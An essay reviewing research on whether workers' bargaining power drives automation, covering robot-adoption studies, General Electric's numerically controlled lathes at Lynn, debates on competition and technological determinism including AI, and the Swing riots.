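Suppose a firm spends 60 on equipment for each worker, each worker's output is worth 100, and the firm and the worker split equally whatever they would together lose if wage talks failed. If the firm can resell the equipment for 60, only 40 is at stake and the worker gets 20. If the equipment has no resale value, all 100 is at stake and the worker gets 50. The firm also gets 50, which doesn't cover the 60 it spent.

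A firm that foresees this can protect itself in two ways. It can buy robots, which do not bargain, for jobs they can do entirely, and it can invest less in equipment that still needs people to run it. Presidente's model therefore predicts that firms will buy more robots and less of the other machinery when workers have strong bargaining power.

Comparing whole countries is a weak test of whether conflict with workers leads employers to automate. Presidente compares 53 countries and finds that labour institutions account for up to a third of the variation in robot adoption. But Japan fits this pattern badly, because its unions cover under a fifth of employees, yet its carmakers use about as many robots per worker as French ones. Presidente also estimates that population ageing, which makes workers scarcer even without a labour dispute, has an effect about as large as that of labour institutions.

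His main test instead compares industries within countries, using data on 18 industries in 35 mostly rich OECD countries between 1993 and 2015. He estimates an industry's sunk costs from how little second-hand equipment it buys, since low purchases suggest that its machines are hard to resell. He bases these estimates on American figures, then leaves the United States out of the analysis so that its own robot purchases cannot distort the result. He asks whether robots go disproportionately to industries with high sunk costs in countries where institutions favour workers. High wages across a whole country could not easily produce that pattern, because they would raise costs in all its industries.

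He finds the pattern for three of his four measures of workers' strength: constitutional labour rights, employee representation, and the share of employees covered by union agreements. In industries with sunk costs well above average, moving from the bottom of these scales to the top is associated with 0.2 to 0.4 more new robots per thousand workers each year. The average across his data is just under 0.5, so this difference is large, though it compares opposite extremes. Two of the three estimates are statistically significant only at the loosest conventional level.

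Union membership is the measure that most obviously reflects workers' own organisation. Presidente finds no relationship between it and automation in the main test, but does find one when measuring sunk costs by investment as a share of output. Membership can be a poor guide to workers' power, since few people in France belong to a union but union agreements cover almost everyone. Even so, this mixed result is weaker evidence for the workerist view than a consistent relationship would be.

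Total investment shows the opposite pattern, as the model predicts. In industries with high sunk costs, total investment per worker is about 26 per cent lower where the constitution protects labour rights. The estimate for employee representation is similar, but those for union membership and coverage are too uncertain to support a conclusion. This pattern supports Presidente's argument, because an employer who simply found labour expensive would have less reason to cut investment most where equipment is hard to resell. But it contradicts Tronti's larger claim that struggle drives capitalist development, since strong workers seem to discourage investment overall even though they encourage one kind of machine.

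Presidente also tests the effect of strikes directly. He compares strike records from the early 1990s in five broad sectors, including manufacturing, mining and agriculture, with robot purchases from 1995 to 2013. Few countries have data on robot prices, so he uses the falling price of American semiconductors as a proxy. If employers automate to escape strikes, the sectors with the most strikes should have increased their robot purchases most as robots became cheaper.

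In OECD countries, a 10 per cent fall in the semiconductor price was associated with about 60 more robot purchases a year, or 14 per cent of the annual average, in sectors where unusually many workers had been on strike. Measuring conflict by the number of strikes or the total number of days lost gave similar results, but measuring it by days lost per worker did not.

That exception may be important, although Presidente suggests that poor data on the number of workers could explain it. The three measures that show a link all tend to be higher in large sectors, and his test uses the number of robots rather than robots per worker. A large sector would have more strikers than a small one and would buy more robots when prices fell, even if neither affected the other. He removes each sector's average purchases, but a large sector could still increase its purchases more when prices fell. The strike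 results therefore fit the idea that conflict leads to automation but give it little independent support.

Presidente's comparison of industries within countries is the best evidence here that workers' bargaining power affects automation beyond the effect of general wage levels. He does not claim to have proved causation. His data cover whole industries, so they cannot show which firms faced workers with strong bargaining power or why those firms bought robots.

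### Jobs that pay a rent

In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) test the prediction about which jobs employers automate first. In their model, a firm compares the cost of doing a task by machine with the cost of paying a worker to do it, including any rent the worker earns. If two tasks are equally easy to automate and take equally skilled workers, the firm saves more by automating the one whose workers earn a rent.

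They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and whether they were immigrants, and estimated how much of each group's work employers automated between 1980 and 2016. They inferred this from how far robots, software and specialised machinery had reduced labour's share of income in 49 industries, and from which groups did the routine work there. Workers in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15 to 20 per cent of their tasks, while those with postgraduate degrees lost few.

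The evidence about rents comes from how wages changed within each group. The lowest-paid members probably earn no rent, so automation should lower their wages only by making their kind of labour less valuable in general. Higher-paid members may also lose jobs that paid unusually well for people like them, so their wages should fall further. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that for every 10 percentage points of tasks lost, wages fell by about 16 per cent in the lower part of a group and by 25 to 30 per cent between its 70th and 90th percentiles. At the very top, the fall was about as small as at the bottom. They suppose this is because nobody could yet automate some of the best-paid tasks.

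They estimate from these differences that automation removed workers from jobs that paid about 35 per cent more than the workers could have earned elsewhere. Some of the extra pay may have been compensation for danger or boredom. Adjusting wages for job quality, using a 1977 survey, lowered their estimate of the lost rent from 37 to 28 per cent. They also checked other signs of rent, such as how much people lose when they are laid off and how rarely they quit, and again found that the groups most exposed to automation had moved out of high-rent jobs.

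This is good evidence that employers automate where workers earn rents, but not that they do so because workers fight. Rents can come from a union contract, a licensing rule or a custom about fair pay. Employers may also choose to pay more than they have to so that people will work hard and stay, which economists call an efficiency wage. A workerist could fairly describe efficiency wages as a product of struggle, since the employer is paying to turn labour-power into actual work, but licensing is harder to describe that way. The study does not separate these sources, so its results would be the same even if no manager had ever thought about unions.

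Acemoglu and Restrepo support one of Marx's suspicions, that an employer can profit from a machine that adds little to what society produces. The employer saves the worker's whole wage, including the rent, but the worker then moves to a job where an extra worker adds less to output. They estimate that this loss cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of the productivity gains from automation over the period. The calculation assumes that rents are rigid, so workers do not save their jobs by accepting lower pay. In some workplaces a union might negotiate a pay cut to save jobs, and the employer would then have less reason to automate.

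### Strong workers who accept the machines

All of this assumes that workers' strength is a problem for employers. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, studied more than 20,000 European workplaces and found that those with shop-floor employee representation were more likely to use robots and other advanced digital tools. This fits the workerist prediction, but Belloc and colleagues attribute it to cooperation, suggesting that representatives encourage practices that help people and machines work better together.

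Their other results favour that reading. In an earlier version of the paper, *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice* (2022), they report that representation led to more training and more innovation in production methods, with no evidence of job losses. An employer trying to do without its workers is unlikely to train them. Presidente also acknowledges that, in this research, the link between representation and robots is stronger where workers and managers cooperate well. If employers were buying robots to use against their workers, one would expect the link to be strongest where relations were bad.

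Dauth and colleagues also found that robots in Germany displaced fewer workers in areas with higher union membership. Presidente finds this difficult to reconcile with his argument and suggests that German industrial relations are too unusual to generalise from. The results may be easier to reconcile than he allows, because he studies how many robots firms buy, while Dauth and colleagues study what happens to workers when robots arrive. A strong union could give a firm a reason to automate and still make it keep its staff.

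Representation may also affect how managers design jobs. *Coevolution of Job Automation Risk and Workplace Governance* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2021) proposes a model in which workplaces settle into one of two stable patterns: either employees have representation and jobs that are hard to automate, or they have no representation and jobs that are easier to automate. This is nearly the reverse of the prediction that employers automate more where workers are strong. The model could still be consistent with the robot findings if firms with representation buy machines that assist people in varied jobs.

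Most of this research concerns robots and older software. *Robots and Worker Voice* (2020), the first version of the study by Belloc and colleagues, did cover AI software in 28 countries and found that it too was more common where employees had representation. But it appeared before companies widely used large language models, which can do many kinds of office work that earlier software could not.

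Burdin, Dughera and colleagues (2023) studied control more directly in *Contested Transparency*. They examined more than 21,000 European workplaces and found that managers were more likely to use digital monitoring where employees had representation. A workerist would say that managers respond to worker organisation by watching workers more closely. But employees may also tolerate monitoring more readily when a representative can challenge its misuse, which would make it a better investment for the firm. A comparison of workplaces at a single moment can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would have to follow workplaces over years in which employees gained or lost representatives, and see whether the monitoring came before or after the change.

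## Did the new machine tools dictate how machinists worked?

On a numerically controlled lathe, a punched tape carries the instructions for cutting a part. Someone has to work out from a drawing where the cutting tool should go, how fast the metal should turn and how fast the tool should advance, and code these instructions. Someone also has to mount the metal, set the tools, run the tape and deal with unforeseen problems. A firm can give the programming to office staff and the operation to machinists on the shop floor, or let machinists do much of both.

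Even if managers chose numerical control partly to weaken machinists, as the historian David Noble argued, buying the machines did not guarantee that result. Two firms with the same equipment could organise the work differently. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011; first published 1984) describes a company that tried two ways of organising it in the same building.

### The price of a button-pusher

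General Electric made controls for these machines and was also one of their largest users. It used many of them in aircraft engine plants, including the River Works in Lynn, Massachusetts, which had a militant union local. The company put operators of numerically controlled lathes in pay grade R-17, two grades below machinists on ordinary lathes, although the two groups often did the same work. Its negotiators said that the control tape removed the need for individual judgement.

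The operators disagreed. They had to check measurements while a tape was running, adjust for worn tools and uneven castings, and stop the machine if it was about to ruin a part. When they tried out the program for a new part, the chance of an error was above 90 per cent. Some managers seem to have valued this skill more than the company admitted, because they were quietly paying two operators the higher rate, R-19, in return for more output. When the other operators found out in October 1964, they walked off the job, and about 600 people eventually took part. The whole plant went on strike the following January, and after 28 days the company conceded the higher rate.

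During the dispute, a union researcher asked how other unions had fared with automatic equipment. Pay had stayed the same in some places and fallen in others, and the only pattern he found was that the result seemed to depend on each local's power and skill in negotiation. The machine therefore did not determine the pay grade, but he reported no case in which pay had risen, which suggests that automatic equipment put unions on the defensive even where they were strong.

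The strike settled the operators' pay, but production remained poor. Managers wanted the lathes to run under tape control 80 per cent of the time. Operators could change the programmed speeds with a control called the override, and managers suspected them of using it to slow cuts and restrict output. An engineer drew up a plan to lock the overrides, but the company never carried it out. According to Noble, this was because operators needed the overrides to make good parts.

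Operators could also hurt production by doing only what they were told. Some told managers that they would work like button-pushers if the company treated them that way, and they stopped stepping in when a tape was going wrong. The area with the plant's most advanced machines soon had the highest scrap rate, the highest staff turnover and the lowest productivity.

This was costly because the machines were expensive. Suppose interest, depreciation and repairs on a lathe come to $4,000 a month. That is $10 per hour if the lathe cuts metal for 400 hours, but $20 if breakdowns and quarrels reduce that to 200. Putting the operator on a lower pay grade is unlikely to save $10 an hour. General Electric had told the union that the control tape removed the need for operators' judgement, but it now lost more money whenever they withheld that judgement, which gave them leverage.

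### Seven lathes without a foreman

By 1968 the engine division planned to double its sales within ten years and to double its stock of numerically controlled machines. It already had 52, worth over $5 million, but could not get enough work out of them. A team of managers studied the problem and, unusually for the plant, blamed the company instead of the workforce. They decided it had designed the jobs badly, leaving operators with no challenge and no sense of involvement in production.

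Their remedy, the Pilot Program, began that autumn with seven lathes, 21 operators and three leaders. The group had no foreman. Its members could take lunch when it suited the work, and they received a 10 per cent bonus. They helped correct faulty tapes, made minor repairs, inspected the first part of each batch and worked with the planners on methods. The company deliberately left the limits of these responsibilities vague and told the union that the experiment was meant to find them.

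Both parties also had other motives. General Electric was about to abolish piecework in the division because workers had learned to earn more from it than the company wanted to pay. An internal plan proposed announcing this together with the new arrangement, to make the loss of piecework easier to accept. The union immediately saw that the two were connected. It joined mainly for the bonus, but it also hoped to make the bonus a permanent rate and extend the arrangement to the rest of the plant.

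When managers interviewed the participants six months later, both operators and managers were divided. Some operators had begun to think about their work at home, while others suspected that the company only wanted to learn what they knew. One manager said the group had shown that it could run the area without a foreman, but another wanted to put a "hard-hitting foreman" in charge.

In June 1970 the company went further and let the operators take over scheduling and most of the paperwork, and refuse poor parts from the previous stage of production. The operators declined to discipline one another. Noble reports that output and machine use improved immediately and that losses from spoiled work fell. The following year the company extended the programme to about 60 people, covering all the numerically controlled lathes in the area.

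The operators took on much of a foreman's job and some of a planner's, but programming remained largely in the office. Operators worked with programmers to correct tapes, though the company taught them only the basics of numerical control and how to set up and run the machines, not how to write or edit programs.

### Why the company ended it

Nobody established whether the programme paid for itself. Its manager, Austin De Groat, calculated in 1970 that it had saved the company $190,000. A General Motors executive who visited in 1972 was impressed by the reduction in scrap and the absence of grievances, and urged GM to try something similar. But he noted that the managers at Lynn could not prove they had cut costs, because they had set no firm baseline and the products had changed.

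That summer, General Electric told the union that it saw no significant fall in labour costs and no improvement in quality or machine use. By 1974 one manager estimated that the programme cost $800,000 a year, far more than he thought it was worth. The union objected that the company still judged machine use by the share of time a lathe ran under tape control. This measure penalises an operator who takes over from the tape to save a part, and it doesn't account for time lost when managers fail to schedule enough work.

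Head office had been uneasy for some time. In May 1971 Don Sorenson, its manager of employee relations, asked the Lynn managers what it would mean in the long run to delegate management responsibilities to hourly workers, "especially in a unionized plant". He also asked whether the company was paying too much. The bonus did not fit the company's pay structure, and union locals in several other states had become interested in it. Operators of ordinary machines at Lynn were petitioning to join the program.

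In March 1974 the company said it would withdraw from the programme, but then agreed to a further trial on conditions that removed most of its distinctive features. Foremen and fixed lunch breaks returned, and the area's new manager complained about operators reading newspapers. Production suffered, and managers took this as proof that the operators could not manage themselves. The programme formally ended in April 1975, although the company agreed to phase out the bonuses over the period to 1979. By Noble's account, output and quality then fell again, and the area once more held up production.

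Noble concludes that General Electric knowingly sacrificed profitable production to keep control. Sorenson's memo shows that head office worried about authority, and the return of the foremen is hard to explain as a way to save money. But the memo also discusses cost. A manager who believed the $800,000 estimate could have ended the programme for financial reasons alone, and the disputed figures do not show that anyone at head office thought it was profitable. If, as MacKenzie argues, employers value control as a means to profit, head office might instead have accepted losses in one building to avoid higher pay and weaker supervision in all the others.

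Noble drew mainly on the files of the union local, especially its minutes of meetings with management. He also interviewed union officials, operators and managers, many of whom still worked for the company and asked him not to name them. The strikes, the terms of the programme and the objections from head office are therefore documented, but the managers' motives are less certain. A union official recalled that managers feared there would be no end to expansion once they let in the ordinary machines. A manager who had supported the programme gave a similar account, surmising that his colleagues may have cared less about productivity than about established work rules.

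### Who wrote the programs

Other American firms tried to keep programming away from machinists. Noble cites a study of five aircraft companies in which managers generally thought that the new machines needed no more skill than the old ones. In 1969 Earl Lundgren published a study of seven Midwestern shops, all of which wanted to move as much planning as possible from the shop floor to the office. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), including Noble, examined about two dozen firms in 1978 and saw a "definite thrust" towards deskilling. Most of this evidence comes from managers, so it shows more about what they wanted than about what machinists did.

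Supervisors at the Torrin Company, a Connecticut manufacturer of spring-winding machinery, told the MIT researchers that operators couldn't do the programming because they wouldn't understand the programming language. But much of the programming was fairly simple, and the researchers had seen operators reading the coded tapes to catch mistakes before they happened. Under questioning, the supervisors eventually conceded, "We don't want people on the floor making programs."

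A machinist at Boeing told Noble that he could have programmed his milling machine, but the company did not allow it. Boeing had fitted the machine with a switch for asking the office's permission to go to the toilet. In his previous work making prototypes, he was given a drawing and planned everything else himself.

Firms differed in how they paid operators of numerically controlled machines. At the toolmaker Kearney and Trecker in Milwaukee, these operators earned less than those on ordinary machines. At Brown and Sharpe in Rhode Island they earned the same or more, because managers thought small errors on such expensive equipment would be very costly. Yet Brown and Sharpe's managers also wanted to take the skill out of the operator's job, so even a well-paid machinist could have little say over how to make a part.

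Research that looked beyond these firms found more variety. *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (Kelley 1990) examined how workplaces that let blue-collar workers program the machines differed from those that did not. Both arrangements existed, so the machines did not require one division of labour. Case studies from several countries also found no overriding pattern of deskilling and little sign of a general rise in skill. Outcomes depended on the version of the technology, the country's industrial relations, how the firm had previously organised work, and whether it ran into unexpected technical problems.

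National habits may explain some of the variation. Sorge, Hartmann and colleagues (1982), in *New Technology and Craftsmen's Skills in Great Britain and West Germany*, criticised explaining the effects of microelectronics by technical necessity or by the workings of capitalism, since both explanations tend to overlook differences between countries. They suggested that firms may use the same kind of computer-controlled machine for different purposes, depending on the traditions around them. This is plausible, since machinists who have served a long apprenticeship can plan a job themselves, and an employer would waste their training by moving all the planning to an office.

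It is also a problem for Marxian explanations of deskilling. Britain and West Germany were both capitalist countries in which employers had to turn labour-power into work. If their firms used the machines differently, the conflict between employers and workers cannot by itself explain how either country used them. A Marxist could reply that the conflict takes different forms in different countries, but that explanation depends largely on the institutions that shape the conflict.

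By the late 1980s, researchers were moving away from the idea that automation deskills workers. In *Automation and skill*, Adler (1987) reviewed successive schools of thought and found that the most recent work, from several countries, favoured the view that automation generally enhances skill when firms implement it effectively. In *Automation and Skill*, Adler and Borys (1989) later reviewed three generations of research on numerical control alone.

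The condition about effective implementation matters. General Electric's lathes ran badly when the company treated operators as button-pushers, which fits Adler's view that such machines work best with skilled people. The company still went back to close supervision. Evidence that a technology works best with skilled workers therefore doesn't show that employers will use it that way. Adler also wanted a broader concept of skill that included responsibility. Under that concept, an operator who plans less but is responsible for a more expensive machine might count as more skilled, though the machinist at Boeing would probably have disagreed.

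*The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment*, a 1984 study by the US government's Office of Technology Assessment, found that the equipment tended to improve working conditions but could also make jobs stressful or monotonous. It attributed the differences to how firms designed and introduced the technology and to what managers wanted from it.

### Cheap computers and small shops

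Early numerical control suited large firms. The machines were expensive, programming was complicated, and many of the first buyers were aircraft manufacturers with Air Force money. Small workshops could rarely afford a separate programming office.

Cheaper electronics changed this during the 1970s. Manufacturers began to build a small computer, and later a microprocessor, into the machine's control unit, which became known as computer numerical control. The unit could store a program, so an operator could correct a mistake at the machine without waiting for a new tape. An operator could also write a new program while cutting the first part, entering one instruction at a time, and the machine would then repeat the sequence. This gave the machinist a similar role to the one in record-playback, except that the machine repeated instructions the machinist had entered instead of a recording of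 the machinist's movements.

Japanese companies supplied much of this cheaper equipment. One American vendor, General Numeric, was a joint subsidiary of Japan's Fujitsu Fanuc and Germany's Siemens. Its controls let the operator enter dimensions from a blueprint, then calculated the geometry and generated the machine instructions. This removed much of the difficulty that had justified a separate programming office, and made programming practical for a shop with a handful of employees.

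General Numeric sold the same product to large firms with a different argument, that managers could lock the operator out of the control's memory and send programs from a central computer. General Electric was among the firms that did lock operators out, and at one or more of its sites an operator caught with a key to the controls faced immediate dismissal. Machinists in a small shop might write programs on the same control that machinists at a large plant were not allowed to use for programming.

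How common each arrangement was depended partly on what kind of shop the machines were in. The New York Review of Books published an exchange about this in December 1984, after the journalist James Fallows reviewed Noble's book there. B. Kuttner, who ran a computer tool and die company in Michigan, wrote that Noble had generalised from the wrong firms. He said that about 90 per cent of numerically controlled machines in production were in job shops, which make small batches of parts to order. He attributed the figure to an estimate by the machine tool builders' trade association, though he was writing on holiday without his references.

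Kuttner was thinking of very small businesses. In the tool and die trade, he wrote, 90 per cent of companies had fewer than fifty employees and more than half had fewer than ten. These shops bought the new machines because they often needed between 50 and 2,000 copies of a part, too many to make economically by hand and too few to justify a machine built for that part alone. He said he had never seen a shop switch successfully without an experienced machinist in control. The machinist now planned the cutting as well as doing it, which Kuttner called the opposite of deskilling.

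Fallows agreed that Noble had overstated the case for deskilling but disputed Kuttner's figure of 90 per cent. In a 1983 inventory by the trade journal *American Machinist*, 60 per cent of numerically controlled equipment was in plants with more than one hundred employees. That leaves at most 40 per cent for all smaller plants, so Kuttner's figure cannot be right if it refers to shops with fewer than fifty people. Fallows suggested that some of the confusion arose because a large factory can contain several job shops. He also noted that the smallest establishments were increasing their share, so Kuttner's description might become more typical.

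The inventory is better evidence than a figure recalled from memory, but it does not fully support Noble's argument. The larger plants also had 60 per cent of all machine tools, so by 1983 numerical control was no more concentrated in them than other equipment was. Many owners who had no bureaucracy to strengthen had evidently found the machines worth buying. Noble's emphasis on managerial control does little to explain why these owners bought them.

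Counts of machines by plant size do not show who programmed the machines. Kuttner based his belief that machinists kept control on his own experience in the trade, but working in a small shop did not guarantee that control. *American Machinist* reported on a small shop in Lincoln, Nebraska, whose manager had chosen a man with an intellectual disability to run an automatic machining centre because he would patiently load it exactly as he had learned to. Operators in large plants could also do skilled work, as those at Lynn did for several years.

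Some employers did deskill machinists, and many more wanted to, but the evidence does not show that numerical control generally lowers skill. Noble himself wrote that there was no technical reason to separate programming from operating the machine. He seems to have thought that managers would usually deskill workers as long as they had the power to, which is a weaker claim than the one Fallows attributed to him, that automation almost inevitably deskills workers.

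How a technology is used can therefore remain undecided after a firm has installed it. In the insurance example, two companies could buy identical software, and only one might let its claims handlers change the software's decisions. But the employer mostly makes this choice. The operators at Lynn won their pay grade by striking, but their wider authority depended on an agreement that either side could end. The company ended it when head office lost patience, without needing to replace any lathes.

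## Does competition leave employers a choice?

General Electric ran its lathes at Lynn badly for years and stayed in business. It was a large company with many other sources of profit, and the armed forces bought many of its engines. A small manufacturer that wasted as much machine time might have lost its customers within months. Someone who believes competition leaves employers no choice can therefore accept all of Noble's findings and argue that General Electric had a choice only because it faced so little competition.

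### The case for necessity

In *Capital*, Marx used an imaginary trade to explain how competition can leave an employer no choice. A worker in this trade makes 12 articles in a 12-hour day. Each sells for a shilling, or 12 pence, and uses up sixpence worth of materials and equipment. For each worker, the employer takes in 12 shillings a day, spends six on materials and equipment and five on wages, and keeps one.

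Then one employer finds a way for a worker to make 24 articles a day. He has twice as many to sell, so he cuts the price to tenpence to attract buyers. He now takes in 20 shillings, spends 12 on materials and equipment and five on wages, and keeps three.

A rival who keeps the old method and matches the new price takes in 10 shillings a day per worker but still spends 11, so he loses a shilling. In Marx's phrase, a "coercive law of competition" forces him to adopt the new method. Once every employer has it, the price falls to ninepence and, if wages stay the same, each employer again makes one shilling a day per worker.

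This explanation does not depend on what employers want, because an owner who keeps the old method faces the same loss whether he is fond of his workers or afraid of them.

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe made a similar argument about whole societies. States compete in war and trade, and a state that passes up a technology that makes its rivals richer or better armed may have to copy them later or lose to them. In the long run, he argued, this rivalry limits the technical paths societies can take, whatever their people would have preferred. Dafoe called this "military–economic adaptationism" and offered it as a mechanism for technological determinism, a term he thought scholars used mostly to dismiss other people's claims.

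He also thought that determinists and their critics could both be right, depending mainly on the scale they looked at. A historian who follows one factory for five years will see managers and unions making decisions, while one who compares continents over five centuries will see firearms and railways spreading almost everywhere. But the larger scale leaves out much of what matters to workers, such as whether railwaymen had pensions and an eight-hour day, which they did in some countries with railways and not in others.

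Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go much further. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley and say that barriers can only delay its arrival. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their examples, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

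Like Heilbroner, Barnett and colleagues cite simultaneous discoveries as part of their case, such as the method of smelting aluminium that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found independently in 1886. They add that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a society that had developed separately for over 10,000 years and yet had irrigation, currency, tax officials and a standing army. This is convergence at Dafoe's larger scale. However, the Spanish had steel weapons and the Aztecs did not, and this difference had major consequences for both.

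On adoption, they compare giving a cleaner better tools with building a robot that does the whole job. Better tools still require a person in every room, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They think this applies to virtually every job, so they expect systems that replace people to eventually beat tools that assist them. They also expect any country that declines to adopt AI to fall far behind.

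Barnett and colleagues accept that people have held back some technologies, such as nuclear power in the United States. They argue that a technology is easy to constrain when substitutes work about as well and cost little more, as coal and gas do. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Yet only about nine countries have them today. Some of the others rely on an ally's weapons, and many have signed a treaty not to acquire them. The pressure on a country to adopt a technology therefore depends partly on its arrangements with other countries.

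Two of their other examples are laws that failed. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, but the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. In both cases, a single government tried to control something that people elsewhere could copy.

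Human cloning is harder for them to explain, because governments have held it back worldwide. They answer that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. That is fair, but it makes their theory hard to test, because whenever people refuse a technology, the theory's defenders can say that the advantage was too small or too slow to count.

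In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit objects that the essay denies human agency altogether, even though his own work on gradual disempowerment relies heavily on competition. He concedes that humanity is not a very coordinated agent now, but thinks it could become one and then choose among technologies. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago argues that people can at least speed up some technologies relative to others. *Human Agency at Stake* reports Ilija Lichkovski's critique that technical development leads to divergent outcomes.

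It is hard to say in general whether humanity could become more coordinated. The concession about substitutes is easier to apply, because it makes the answer depend on how much more the restrained method costs.

### How a wasteful method can win

Suppose several firms make the same metal part and can choose between two methods. Method A relies on skilled machinists and uses resources worth 100 per part, including materials, equipment and the machinists' time, valued at what they could earn elsewhere. Their strong union has won them a worker rent of 15 on top of that, so each part costs the firm 115. Method B uses more equipment and fewer skilled people, and needs resources worth 106 per part. Its operators have little bargaining power and earn no rent, so each part costs the firm 106.

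B is the more wasteful method because it takes 6 more in resources to make the same part. But a firm that switches to B saves 9. The machinists lose 15, of which 9 goes to the firm and 6 pays for the extra resources.

If the first firm to switch cuts its price from 115 to 110, it makes 4 on every part while firms using A lose 5. The other firms then have to switch too, even if their managers prefer A and get on well with the union. As they do, competition pushes the price towards 106, and the saving passes to their customers.

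Managers at the last firm to switch would truthfully tell a historian that competition forced them to. Managers at the first firm might admit, also truthfully, that they had wanted to escape the union's wage claims. The union's power made B cheaper for the employer, and competition then forced the other firms to adopt it. So even if most employers in an industry had no choice about adopting a machine, it may not have been the most efficient one available, and conflict with workers may have contributed to its success.

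The result changes if the machinists' rent is only 5. A then costs 105, and the competition that had forced firms to adopt B now keeps them using A, because a firm that bought the new equipment would have to sell at a loss. The machinists would keep their jobs at any rent below 6, and a rent of 5 is better for them than none, so one might expect the union to accept a cut.

But the union may not know what B costs, and managers who want a pay cut have a reason to understate that cost. The machinists may also suspect that the firm will cut their pay and buy the equipment anyway.

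The machinists could keep their full rent if a union contract or a law required every seller to use A. Customers would then pay 115. This could last a long time, but an outsider who used B could sell the part for 106. The outsider might be a foreign manufacturer, a workshop in a region without unions or a new company that never signed the contract. The firms using A would then have to bring the outsider under the same rule, keep its parts out of the market or give up A.

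Now suppose that B costs only 20. A would still cost 100 if the machinists gave up their entire rent, so that concession can't save it. Nor can a manager's loyalty or a few customers' preference for skilled work. Only a rule that covers the whole market can preserve A. Customers would then pay at least 80 more for each part, which gives them a strong reason to evade the rule or lobby against it.

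Employers and workers therefore have less room for choice as the cost gap grows. When B costs 106, the outcome depends on bargaining, law and habit, so B is not inevitable. When B costs 20, Barnett and colleagues' view is much more plausible. They think AI will have this kind of cost advantage in nearly every occupation, but they assert this without comparing costs for particular jobs.

A large cost gap also leaves more money to share with workers. Suppose firms switch to B, which makes a part for 20, and pay the machinists 15 per part to replace their lost rent. A part then costs 35, still far less than 100. An outsider who paid no compensation could sell at 20, so this arrangement also has to cover the whole market. But it adds 15 to what customers pay per part, whereas keeping A adds at least 80, so it should be easier to defend.

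### When competition is weak

The example assumes that firms with higher costs soon lose their customers, but this can take many years. Suppose 20 of A's cost of 115 is already sunk in equipment. Each part made with A then requires only 95 in new spending, compared with 106 for B, so the firm will keep A until the equipment wears out, even if rivals have pushed the price down to 106. If the equipment lasts twenty years, a forty-five-year-old machinist may retire before the firm replaces it.

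Slow competition can also help an employer who wants to weaken his workers. In a more competitive market, McCormick might have had to give up his costly moulding machines before he had used them to break the union.

Customers also choose between finished products, and they rarely know or care how each component was made. A company with an inefficient machine shop may still do well because its designs are good or its factory is close to its buyers. Competition puts pressure on the company's total costs, so a wasteful method in one department can survive as long as other departments make up for it.

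Tariffs, licences and patents can protect a whole industry from competition. Fiat's home market was largely protected, so it had more time to recover from strikes and its managers' mistakes than an exposed company would have had. Distance or a powerful ally can also shelter states from rivalry, which reduces the pressure on them to copy their neighbours' technology.

Government purchasing can have a more lasting effect. Air Force money meant that early numerical control did not have to pay for itself in an ordinary market, and by the time small workshops bought it, the electronics were much cheaper. A state can support a technique until it is competitive, and competition may then spread it.

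The cost gap therefore depends partly on earlier choices. Record-playback, which ran a tool from a recording of a machinist's movements, might have become much cheaper if it had received as much investment as numerical control, or the investment might have led nowhere. The outcome of competition depends on what existing methods cost, so it is weak evidence of what a neglected method would have cost after twenty years of investment.

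Finally, competition doesn't force firms to pick one method over another when both cost the same. For example, firms that bought the same computer control could either lock machinists out of programming or let them take part. Managers then have to decide on other grounds, and workers may be able to influence the decision.

Dafoe could accept most of this, since his claim is about the long run. But the long run may last decades, and it matters a great deal to workers whether a machine arrives this winter or after they have retired. English farm labourers delayed a machine that threatened their winter work, even though their employers had no formal agreement with one another.

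### Threshing machines after the Swing riots

Threshing separates grain from its husks. English labourers traditionally did it with a flail, a hinged stick that they swung overhead. The work was slow and dusty, but it provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. The Scottish inventor Andrew Meikle built a threshing machine in 1786, and the machines spread more quickly after 1810 as they became cheaper and more reliable. A horse-powered machine increased output per worker about fivefold, and women and boys could run it.

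In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to destroy threshing machines. More than 3,000 riots followed in 45 counties over the next two years, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. Rioters attacked 514 of the machines in the second half of 1830 alone. The labourers also demanded higher wages and more generous poor relief. The unrest became known as the Swing riots because farmers received threatening letters signed by a mythical "Captain Swing". *Swing, Swing Redivivus, or Something after Swing* describes the riots as the biggest single episode of machine-breaking in British history.

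In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to find out which parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1 per cent of parishes with machines and 13.6 per cent of those without. To test whether the machines were a cause of the unrest, they compared parishes by soil. Farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, and wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably. Parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer riots, although before 1830 they had been no calmer than other parishes.

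The government sent in the army and courts passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities carried out only a small share of them. The labourers had more success with their employers. Many farmers agreed to a minimum wage, and many stopped using their machines, either to placate the labourers or because their landlords told them to.

In *Rage Against the Machines*, a working paper revised in 2019, Voth and Caprettini (2017) tried to measure how long this lasted. They counted advertisements for threshing machines and for mowing machines, which also saved labour, in eight separate years between 1832 and 1853. To compare similar farming districts, they looked only at parishes within 35 kilometres of an attack on a threshing machine. A parish at an average distance from a riot adopted 42 per cent more of this machinery than a parish that had experienced one. In the decade after the riots,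 places farther away also had more inventors who registered patents.

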